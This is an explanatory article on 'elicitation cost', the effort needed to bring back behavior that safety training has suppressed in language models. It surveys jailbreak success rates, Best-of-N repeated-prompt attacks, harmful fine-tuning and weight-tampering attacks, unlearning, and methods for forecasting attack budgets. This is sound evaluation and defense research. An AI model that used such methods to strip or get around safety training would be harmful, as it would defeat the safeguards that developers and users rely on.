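# Elicitation cost: measuring how deeply training suppresses a behavior in a language model

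## Suppressed behavior and the ways it comes back

Elicitation cost measures how deeply training has suppressed a behavior in a language model by counting the prompts, computing power, money, expert hours or further training needed to bring the behavior back. Developers routinely train models to stop doing things they are able to do, such as giving instructions for building a weapon. After this training, the behavior often no longer appears in ordinary tests, but those tests are poor evidence of whether the model has also lost the underlying ability.

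Suppose a developer has a model that writes English and French equally well, and trains it never to answer in French. When someone asks it a question in French, it replies in English or apologizes. The model may have lost the ability to write French, or it may be as fluent as before and never use it.

### How a model gets its abilities and its manners

Developers build a model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The bilingual model learns French during this stage because some of the text is in French.

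Post-training comes next and mainly changes behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. For the no-French model, these could be French questions with English answers. Preference training instead uses data on which of several answers people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and a training algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization is a simpler alternative that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate scoring model. In reinforcement learning more generally, the model produces outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can also come from software. For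 example, a program can check a piece of code, and a language detector could give a point for every reply in English.

Post-training can take far less computation than pretraining. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) compares the stages for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and its successor InstructGPT. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60, together less than 2 percent of the pretraining figure. Developers now use more computation for reinforcement learning, especially to teach reasoning. Such a small share makes it plausible that post-training of this kind mostly steers existing abilities, though it doesn't by itself show that the change is shallow.

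### Refusals

Much of the suppression that developers care about takes the form of a refusal, a response that doesn't deliver what the user asked for. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify responses by what they deliver rather than what they announce, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then answer anyway, or agree to answer and then don't. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which complied fully 17 percent of the time and partly another 4 percent. Some refusals cited inability, the developer's policy or the wrongness of the request, and others gave no reason.

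The reason a model gives for refusing is weak evidence of the real reason. A model that speaks good French can reply that it doesn't speak the language. Looking inside the model helps somewhat. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds in six models. For each kind, they measured how the model's internal activity shifts between a prompt it refuses and a nearly identical prompt it answers. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 means identical directions). The differences emerged mainly in the later layers, so the two kinds of refusal can be distinguished even though they share much of the same internal mechanism.

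Some safety training no longer aims simply at refusal. OpenAI gave o3 refusal training, but it gave GPT-5 Thinking what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe-completion training, which teaches the model to help as far as it can without supplying the harmful part. Suppression then appears as an omission from an otherwise useful answer, which is presumably harder to score than an outright refusal.

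### Absent, suppressed or filtered

Send a thousand French questions to a model and get no French back, and there are at least three possible explanations.

The behavior may be absent because the model never learned French. The direct way to arrange this is to keep French out of the pretraining text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to dangerous knowledge. But leaving data out doesn't guarantee that the model can never produce a given output. For example, a model that has never seen a particular phone number may still produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

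The behavior may instead be suppressed, meaning that the model learned French and later training made French replies rare without removing the ability to write them. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Jain and others, who describe fine-tuning as usually adding a "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place.

A filter can also suppress a behavior. The model still answers in French as readily as before, but a separate program discards the reply before the user sees it. Filters can also block the request before it reaches the model. In 2 percent of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, an error message indicated that a safety filter had stopped the request, which they compare to a minimal refusal. Bogen and colleagues classify both filters and behavior-changing training as output suppression, the first applied to the system and the second to the model. The difference matters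 when measuring elicitation cost, because a filter leaves the weights unchanged and protects only against people who have to go through it.

### What an attacker can reach

Who has to go through it depends on access. "Attacker" here means anyone trying to bring the behavior back, including a researcher testing the model.

Most people can only send prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry consortium's test, defines a strictly limited attacker who submits one prompt, sees one response, and has no access to the weights, the training data, the filters or any hidden instructions. Real users can also hold long conversations and adapt as they go. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer used training or safeguards to prevent. A request to continue a French poem might jailbreak the no-French model. Prompts can do much less if the model lacks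 the ability, although someone could paste a French textbook into the prompt for the model to work from. Bogen and colleagues discuss this kind of reintroduction as "ununlearning."

An attacker can do more with a fine-tuning service. Some companies let customers train a closed model, one whose weights stay on the company's servers, on their own examples. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker with this access can only upload data and observe outputs. The company can still screen the data and keep its filters running, but the training changes the weights, which can be enough to bring back suppressed behavior. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and others removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning service, and adds that removing it is far cheaper, and irreversible,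 once the weights are public.

Full access to the weights is the widest level of access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and closed weights can leak. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, train it on anything, or edit its weights and internal activity directly. The provider of a closed model can cut off access or withdraw the model, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules and controls on inputs and outputs don't restrict someone who has the weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly notes that guard models, which filter inputs and outputs, remain useful in a deployed product but can't prevent changes to the weights.

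Someone with full access to the weights can therefore distinguish the three explanations by what it takes to get French from the model. If only a filter was blocking the French, running the model without the filter produces it on the first try. If training suppressed the French, some work will bring it back, and if the model never learned French, someone has to teach it.

### Changing the weights

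That work comes in gradient steps. In one step, the model makes predictions on a small batch of examples, and the training algorithm calculates for every weight which direction of change would reduce the error. It then moves each weight slightly that way. In the simplest version,

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where the gradient points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes.

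Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. It replaces a large grid of weights W with W + BA, where A and B are two thin grids whose product has the same shape as W, and trains only A and B. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and thin grids eight numbers across, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This saves a lot of memory, and Türkoğlu cites a variant that Dettmers and others used to fine-tune a model of 65 billion weights in under 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. So a LoRA step and a full fine-tuning step each count as one step but require different equipment.

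Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behavior from a model. The survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods designed to remove the target from those designed only to suppress it, and describes thorough removal as hard to achieve and harder to guarantee. The strictest alternative is to train a model from scratch without the unwanted data, which is usually prohibitively expensive. Relearning is further training that brings back what unlearning was supposed to remove.

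Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, ran an experiment very close to the French example. They pretrained a small model (about 34 million weights) on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone for 100,000 steps. French almost disappeared from its output before step 100. The model's internal handling of French lasted longer. It still represented a coherent French sentence differently from the same words in scrambled order until roughly step 100, after which that distinction faded.

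Next they took copies of the model from steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, which were hard to tell apart by their writing, and trained each on bilingual text again. The copy from step 100 returned almost immediately to its old level at predicting French. The later copies relearned much more slowly, nearly as slowly as a model that had only ever seen English. That English-only model still learned French faster than a network starting from random weights, presumably because the two languages share structure, so even models that have never learned a behavior can differ in how easily they acquire it.

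In a companion experiment on an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to suppress a pattern varied as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the number needed to erode the model's internal representation of it varied as 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppress the pattern and quadruples the time to erode its representation. They attribute suppression to a steady push, which moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt after t steps, and erosion to random jitter, which partly cancels itself out and moves them only about η√t. Relearning also began to slow before the representations had decayed, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted patterns less and less probable, and relearning had to reverse that first.

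These models are small, and they were fine-tuned on a narrower subset of what they had already learned, with no refusals in the data. Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect only in some cases in code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights.

### Telling two quiet models apart

Larger models can also misbehave at similar rates after safety training and then diverge when retrained. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on insecure code until 29.5 percent of its answers to open-ended questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples reduced the figure to 3.83 percent. A form of reinforcement learning, preceded by a short round of supervised fine-tuning, reduced it to 3.15 percent. Retraining on 18,000 examples of the insecure code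 then raised the figure to 14.82 percent for the first model and 6.28 percent for the second.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found a similar spread in unlearning. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model that had answered 70 percent of a multiple-choice test correctly. Afterwards, the best version from each method scored between 24 and 32 percent, where guessing gives 25. The most effective attack on each model's weights or internal activity then raised the scores to between 36 and 71 percent, and none of the fine-tuning attacks ran for more than 16 gradient steps. The model that reached only 36 percent could barely write fluent text. Two methods that had both scored 26 percent after unlearning rose to 57 and 66 percent.

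If two models refuse every request in a test, their scores are identical, and a longer test of the same kind may well not separate them. Elicitation cost is an attempt to measure how deeply training has changed each model. Researchers attack both models with the same method and compare how much effort it takes to make each one comply.

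## How elicitation cost is defined

Most tests of jailbreak resistance measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the behavior. If the attacker can try each request up to N times, the figure is called ASR@N. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this figure can miss with two models that are asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it at once, and the other refuses nine times before writing it on the tenth attempt. If every request in a test went this way, both models would have an ASR@10 of 100 percent, even though the second took ten times as many attempts. Their ASR@1 would be 100 percent and zero, respectively, which would misleadingly make the second model look secure.

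To find the elicitation cost, an evaluator fixes the success rate instead and looks for the smallest budget that reaches it. Security engineers have long used a similar measure called the work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break a system. A password of four lowercase letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, and a program testing a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. Since both are certain to get in eventually, it is more useful to measure how much work it takes them.

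The general definition below, which no single author proposed, combines the work factor, advice on testing image classifiers, and a proposal for increasing the resources needed to misuse open models.

### Behavior, attacker, unit and threshold

The evaluator starts with a behavior and a judge that recognizes it. For the no-French model, a set of French questions and a language detector would be enough. Harmful behavior is harder to recognize, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Ehghaghi and colleagues used one that answers yes or no. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, used one that scores answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that would help a malicious user more. The judge's mistakes affect the measured cost. For example, a lenient judge that counts vague answers as successes makes the elicitation cost look lower than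 it is.

The cost also depends on who is attacking. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers who test defenses to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because nobody can refute a security claim that leaves these open. They also advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. Access alone can greatly change the cost. In the standard image-classifier tests they describe, an attacker who can see the weights generally needs fewer than 1,000 rounds of adjustment to find an image that fools the classifier, while one who can only submit images and see the outputs may well need more than 100,000 queries.

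A budget needs a unit, such as attempts, arithmetic operations, dollars, hours, training steps or training examples. The best unit is usually whatever the attacker is short of. An attacker with many graphics cards but only ten French sentences to train on can easily run thousands of training steps, so counting examples would measure that attacker's difficulty better than counting steps.

The last choice is the threshold, the success rate at which the behavior counts as recovered. Ehghaghi and colleagues mainly measure the compute needed to reach 50 percent, and note that other uses may call for other thresholds. A low success rate is enough for an attacker who wants a single set of instructions, but someone building a product on the recovered behavior needs a high one. The threshold can also affect comparisons between models. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model,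 and a version of it with extra safety training, using a second language model to rewrite each failed prompt. The original resisted better when the attack used little compute, and the safety-trained version resisted better when it used more, so which model ranks higher can depend on the threshold.

### The cost curve

With these choices made, the evaluator runs the attack at larger and larger budgets and plots the success rate against the budget. The result is the cost curve, and the elicitation cost is the point at which it first reaches the threshold:

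C(τ) = min { b : R(b) ≥ τ }.

Here b is the budget, R(b) is the share of test requests on which the attacker succeeds within that budget, and τ is the threshold. If the attacker can choose among several attacks, R(b) is the highest success rate any of them achieves within budget b.

In an invented example, the no-French model answers 5 percent of the test questions in French after 50 steps of retraining, 35 percent after 100 steps and 60 percent after 200. At a threshold of 50 percent, the measured elicitation cost is 200 steps. The model reaches the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 steps, and finding the point more precisely would require testing more checkpoints in that range.

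Curves like this predate chatbots. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting an attack's success against its number of iterations and continuing until the curve flattens. To check that it has, the evaluator can double the iterations and see whether the success rate still rises. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which compares 15 attacks and 16 defenses for image classifiers, also plots results against the number of iterations or queries, because a result at one budget may not reflect a defense's whole behavior.

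Carlini and colleagues, however, wanted to check that an attack had run long enough, so they looked at the height at which the curve levels off. Elicitation cost is read from the horizontal axis of the same plot. Their remark that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000 is still a useful warning, because a defense that raises the elicitation cost from 100 steps to 1,000 may stop nobody if each step takes little compute.

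Zloczower and colleagues applied the advice to harmful fine-tuning, which trains a released model further on harmful examples to undo its refusals. They saved 21 checkpoints between step 1 and step 3,375 of each attack, measured the model at each one, and called the results cost curves. A curve can fall after rising, as in one run where the harmfulness score peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241. The formula correctly uses the first crossing, because an attacker can stop there and keep that copy of the model.

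When an attacker can repeat prompts, the average number of attempts per request is lower than the limit, because the attacker normally stops once a request succeeds. If half of the requests succeed on the first attempt and the other half never do, an attacker with a limit of ten attempts makes 5.5 per request on average. Ehghaghi and colleagues report the average, but others could reasonably report the limit, so anyone stating a cost should say which one they used.

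A single threshold also discards most of the curve. An alternative is the area under the curve up to some maximum budget B. Dividing that area by B gives the average success rate over all budgets up to B. Ehghaghi and colleagues derive a measure, average efficiency, from this area and report it as success gained per unit of computation. It can separate attacks that a threshold can't. Against one safety-trained model, two of their attacks never reached a 50 percent success rate, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

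The area can be the same for models that behave very differently under attack. A model that complies with half of the requests immediately and never with the rest has an average success rate of 50 percent, and so does a model that refuses every request until the attacker has used half of B and then complies with all of them. The area also changes with B, so it is only comparable between tests that use the same largest budget. The threshold cost is easier to interpret, and the area is more useful as a supplement, especially when many attacks fall short of the threshold.

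### When the attack never succeeds

If the curve ends below the threshold, the cost is censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that it exceeds the largest budget tried. The term comes from statistics. For example, if a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, the researchers know only that those patients lived past its end.

Ehghaghi and colleagues record infinity in such cases, but their attackers had at most ten attempts per request, so "more than ten attempts' worth of compute" would be more exact. Zloczower and colleagues report that one of their defended models remained almost harmless through three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, but they write that they can't say whether it would have withstood a longer attack.

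Censored costs are also hard to average. A mean can't include an infinite value, and leaving out the censored runs removes those in which the behavior was hardest to elicit. The median still works as long as fewer than half of the runs are censored and all runs had the same maximum budget.

### Why a measured cost is only an upper bound

A measured elicitation cost is an upper bound on what the most efficient attack would need, apart from errors by the judge and chance in the choice of test requests. For example, if one evaluator restores French in 200 steps, another may do it in 40. A censored cost doesn't give a lower bound, because it shows only that the attacks in the test needed more than the budget.

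A flat curve doesn't rule out a stronger attack either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on a defended image classifier whose designers had reported 48.4 percent accuracy. A standard attack reduced its accuracy to 20 percent after 50 iterations and 10 percent after 250. Further iterations made no difference, so the attack had converged by the doubling test. But running it three times on each image reduced accuracy to 7 percent, and a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back toward the original, reduced it to zero.

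Cryptographers have the same problem with better-understood systems. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, had undergone two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the expected cost of recovering a key from the small version, HAWK-256, was thought to be 2⁶⁴. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that costs 2³⁸, about 67 million times less, although HAWK had not changed. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000, but later attackers can use the published method without repeating that work. Anyone reporting a cost should therefore also state whether it includes finding the attack or only using it.

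Evaluators can tighten the bound by using stronger attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the specific defense. Ehghaghi and colleagues used no adaptive attacks and expect that such attacks would tighten their estimates. The bound also depends on the attack's training schedule. Zloczower and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 337 steps of each run, so their early checkpoints don't show how little training an attacker with a shorter schedule would need.

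Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting, for each test example, the attack that works best on it. This is the right way to count success rates, because if one attack succeeds on half of the requests and another on the other half, the two together succeed on all of them. But when measuring elicitation cost, the budget must also include the failed attempts if the attacker doesn't know in advance which attack will work.

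A true lower bound would require a proof that no attack has a lower elicitation cost. Researchers have similar proofs for some image classifiers, but Carlini and colleagues note that these proofs cover only specific images and are often too demanding to compute even for modestly sized networks.

### The recovered model has to work

Retraining can damage a model. If the no-French model produces French words after 200 steps but can no longer form a sentence in any language, the attacker hasn't recovered the ability to write French. Zloczower and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model becomes harmful and keeps its general capability, which they measure with 600 questions from four standard tests. In the notation above, the condition becomes

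C(τ, κ) = min { b : R(b) ≥ τ and K(b) ≥ κ },

where K(b) is the model's capability after the attacker has spent b, and κ is the least that the attacker would accept.

The condition matters because some defenses let harmful training proceed but try to ensure that it ruins the model. In one of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while the share of correct answers fell from 57.4 to 50.1 percent, a loss that many attackers would probably accept. In another run, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and the share of correct answers fell from 45.5 to 25.5 percent. With κ at 40 percent, the first model would meet the condition at the end of its run and the second would not. Choosing κ, like choosing τ, requires a judgment about the attacker.

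### A floor and a ceiling

A cost of 200 steps is hard to interpret alone. It could be ten times what the model would have needed without the intervention, or no more. It could also be close to the number of steps needed to teach the behavior to a model that never had it. Running the same attack on two reference models helps distinguish these cases.

One reference model lacks the intervention and sets the floor for elicitation cost. To test a defense added on top of ordinary refusal training, the evaluator uses the model with ordinary refusal training alone. To test the refusal training itself, the evaluator uses the model from before that training, which may comply without any retraining. If it does, the floor is zero steps, so a difference makes more sense than a ratio. Carlini and colleagues give another reason to attack an undefended model. If the attack fails there too, the attack itself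 is probably at fault.

The other reference model never learned the behavior and gives the ceiling. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, made this comparison a goal of training. They wanted developers to be able to release models that raise the cost of a harmful use until an attacker would rather start from scratch, and they defined two quantities to measure progress toward that. The first concerns an attacker with few examples:

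E_data(n) = max_f M(f(θ, D_n)) − max_f M(f(θʳ, D_n)).

D_n is a set of n examples of the harmful task, θ stands for the weights of the released model, θʳ for random weights, f for a training procedure and M for the score after training. The attacker tries every procedure in a set F and keeps the best, and the size of F loosely represents the attacker's resources. E_data is thus the head start that the released model gives over random weights. The second quantity is for an attacker with plenty of data, for whom the advantage lies in saved computation:

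E_compute(p) = C(F, θʳ, p) − C(F, θ, p),

where C(F, θ, p) is the computation needed to reach score p from weights θ. A perfectly self-destructing model would have values of zero or less on the harmful task, and would still be useful for everything else.

Henderson and colleagues tested the idea on a very small version of BERT, an early language model. They wanted to block it from learning to identify a person's gender from a professional biography, while keeping its ability to identify the person's profession. Their method simulates the attacker during training. At each training step, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the blocked task for up to 16 steps, then adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning would have worked less well, while keeping the model good at identifying professions. They then attacked the model with 50 fine-tuning settings and runs of up to 1,000 steps.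 For every number of examples they tried, the attacker did about as well as when starting from random weights. An older method, which removes gender information from the model without simulating the attacker, made no visible difference after fine-tuning.

This small result covers a single blocked task that the developers knew in advance, and Henderson and colleagues measured elicitation cost only in data, leaving computation for later work. But the experiment also shows why the ceiling must be well above the floor. With the original biographies, a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples, presumably because the pronouns revealed it. Floor and ceiling were almost the same, so a defense could hardly raise the elicitation cost. The researchers had to replace the pronouns with neutral ones before the test could measure a defense's effect.

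Training from random weights is an impractical ceiling for a large language model, because the attacker would have to repeat the pretraining. A model whose pretraining text left the behavior out is a more informative comparison, and studies of unlearning use similar comparisons when they plot how quickly a model recovers. The two ceilings can differ, as they did for French in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. Either ceiling limits the true cost only for attackers who could obtain the comparison model and train it. It means little for people who can only write prompts, because a model that never learned French may not produce it however many times they try.

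The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose that bringing French back takes 20 steps without the intervention and 200 steps with it, and that teaching French to a comparable model that never learned it takes 2,000 steps. The intervention multiplies the cost by 200 / 20 = 10. Its position between floor and ceiling on a logarithmic scale is

log(200 / 20) / log(2,000 / 20) = 1 / 2,

so it covers half the distance. On an ordinary scale it covers only 180 of 1,980 steps, or about 9 percent. The logarithmic scale treats every tenfold increase as equally large, which suits costs that range over several orders of magnitude, but "halfway" on that scale doesn't mean that half of the French is gone.

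All three numbers are upper bounds, so the ratio of any two may be higher or lower than the true ratio. If a new attack needs 40 steps instead of 200 and doesn't help against the other two models, the multiplier drops from 10 to 2 and the intervention covers only 15 percent of the distance. If the same attack also reduces the floor from 20 steps to 4, the multiplier remains 10. Evaluators who tune an attack on the undefended model and reuse it unchanged on the defended one will tend to overestimate the defense.

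The multiplier can also shrink when the unit changes, for example from training steps to dollars. If the attacker spends $500 preparing the data and $1 on each training step, the total is $520 without the intervention (20 steps) and $700 with it (200 steps). Taking ten times as many steps raises the total by about 35 percent.

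## Cost in prompt attempts

For someone who can only send prompts, the difficulty of a jailbreak is mainly the number of attempts it takes. One attempt is one prompt and one response, so the count doesn't reflect how much computation or money each exchange takes. The simplest attack is to repeat the same request, which can work because language models normally pick each word partly at random.

### One request

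Suppose the no-French model answers a certain French question in French with probability p on each attempt. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, which is roughly true if each one starts a new conversation. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, an even chance of at least one success takes N = log(0.5) / log(1 − p) attempts, which is 69 when p is 1 percent. For small p, N is about 0.69/p, so a question with p = 0.1 percent takes about 693 attempts. When p is 1 percent, every further 69 attempts halve the remaining chance of failure, so a 99 percent chance of success takes 459 attempts, about seven times as many as an even chance.

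Real attacks can be harder or easier than this. A provider may suspend an attacker's account after twenty harmful requests, but an attacker who reads the refusals may write a better prompt next time.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

A test usually covers many requests, and some are much harder to jailbreak than others. For example, a hypothetical test might have equal numbers of easy, medium and hard French questions, where p is 10, 1 and 0.1 percent respectively. The table gives the share of questions that still have no French answer after a given number of attempts at each.

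| Attempts per question | Easy | Medium | Hard | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The average p in this test is 3.7 percent. If every question had that same p, only about 2 percent would remain after 100 attempts, but 42 percent do. By then the attacker has succeeded on all the easy questions, and the remaining attempts go to questions with a much lower p than average. The share of questions remaining in each group falls exponentially, but the average over the groups falls slowly, at least until the attacker succeeds on the hard questions too.

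Real requests don't come in three grades. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1).

Doubling the number of attempts, N, then roughly halves the failure rate, however many attempts the attacker has already made. The failure rate follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to N raised to a fixed negative power.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result. Under mild conditions, the average failure rate falls as N^(−b) for large N exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Intuitively, the requests left after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and adding up the density from 0 to 1/N gives a share proportional to N^(−b). A small b means the test contains many requests that almost never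 succeed. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the failure rate.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Researchers saw the power law in jailbreaking data before this explanation of it appeared. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models 159 harmful requests repeatedly, with small random changes each time, until the model complied or the attempts ran out. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate was 0.6 percent with one unmodified prompt, 41 percent after 100 varied attempts and 78 percent after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89 percent. These percentages are for 2024 models and are no guide to current ones, but the method of analysis is still used.

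Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula

−log(ASR@N) = a N^(−b)

to each model's results. When the ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the failure rate, so this is again a power law. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while a varied a good deal. Solving the formula for N shows why that matters for elicitation cost:

N = (a / −log τ)^(1/b),

where τ is the threshold. If two models share b, the ratio of their costs is the same at every threshold. It can also be large. With b = 0.3, a model whose a is twice as high takes about ten times as many attempts to jailbreak, whether the attacker wants half of the requests or nearly all of them.

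Hughes and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR.

When Hughes and colleagues combined random variation with another published jailbreak method, the attempts needed for a 74 percent ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. A successful prompt produced a harmful answer only about 20 percent of the time when it was sent again, so an attacker who wants the behavior repeatedly has to keep making attempts, though far fewer than for the first success.

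Schaeffer and colleagues later analyzed the same data request by request. Each request's failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula for a single request predicts, and the power law appeared only in the average. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attack had broken it on all 159 requests within the budget, so the average included no requests on which the attack almost never succeeds, which would have slowed its fall.

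### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Ten thousand attempts on every request is a lot of testing. SABER, a method that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced in January 2026, tries to get the same information from about a hundred. It assumes that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

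p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1).

The parameter α controls how many requests lie near p = 0, and β how many lie near p = 1. Near zero the density behaves like p^(α−1), so a power law with exponent α follows:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. To estimate α and β, the evaluator makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the values under which those counts are most likely.

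The version of SABER that usually predicts best doesn't need the constant in square brackets. The failure rate is that constant times n^(−α) after n attempts and the same constant times N^(−α) after N, so dividing one by the other removes it:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator, because it starts from the success rate the evaluator actually measured at n.

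The test covered 159 harmful requests and twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the anchored estimator predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The introduction of the February 2026 version gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve individual errors.

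The simpler method used for comparison, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, missed by 12.04 points. If a request never succeeded in 100 attempts, this method sets p = 0 and predicts that it will never succeed, even if its true p is 0.5 percent and a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success. For random variation against GPT-4.1-mini, under one judge, the measured figure was 93 percent; the simpler method predicted 77 percent and SABER predicted 89 percent.

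The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that doesn't always hold. Nine of the twelve combinations passed a statistical test of fit. The other three tended to have too many requests that almost always failed or almost always succeeded. SABER's predictions were still fairly accurate for those three, at least over a tenfold extrapolation.

### What the exponent does to the cost

Two models can look identical at 100 attempts and have very different elicitation costs. Suppose that both have an ASR of 20 percent at that point, and that α is 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Turning the anchored formula around gives the attempts needed to reach a threshold τ:

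N = n [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

For τ = 50 percent the bracket is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The first model needs 100 × 1.6^2.5, or about 324 attempts per request, and the second needs 100 × 1.6^10, or about 11,000. At a threshold of 90 percent the gap becomes absurd, with roughly 18,000 attempts for the first model and over 100 billion for the second. A low α therefore means a slow rise and a high cost. (One sentence in the paper by Feng and colleagues has this the wrong way round, but their formula is right.)

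The same formula shows why the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR is harder to predict than the ASR after a given number of attempts. The curve is nearly flat, so a small error in ASR corresponds to a large error in the number of attempts. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the second model's α is between 0.08 and 0.12. The predicted ASR at 1,000 attempts is then between 33 and 39 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes, but the predicted number of attempts needed for a 50 percent ASR ranges from 5,000 to 36,000.

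Feng and colleagues suggest reporting the predicted budget, which is effectively the elicitation cost in attempts, as its own measure of robustness. In a short published test, they used 200 attempts per request to predict how many would be needed for a 95 percent attack success rate in three combinations. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured values were 484, 320 and 223. Errors of 4 to 19 percent are good, but every target was less than three times the 200 attempts already made, and all three curves were steep.

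Differences in the exponent can also reverse the ranking of attacks as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared random variation with ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a language model trained to write text that weakens refusals. The fitted distributions imply first-attempt success rates of about 27 percent for ADV-LLM and 15 percent for random variation. By the fifteenth attempt random variation was ahead, and at 1,000 attempts it had reached 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for ADV-LLM. The fitted α was 0.37 for random variation and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, which succeeded on many requests early but made slower progress on the rest. An evaluator who chose the stronger attack from single attempts would have overestimated the number of attempts needed to reach a high success rate.

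### Does the power law hold?

These forecasts all assume that the exponent stays fixed as N grows. Two papers from 2026 dispute this assumption, but they disagree about why it fails.

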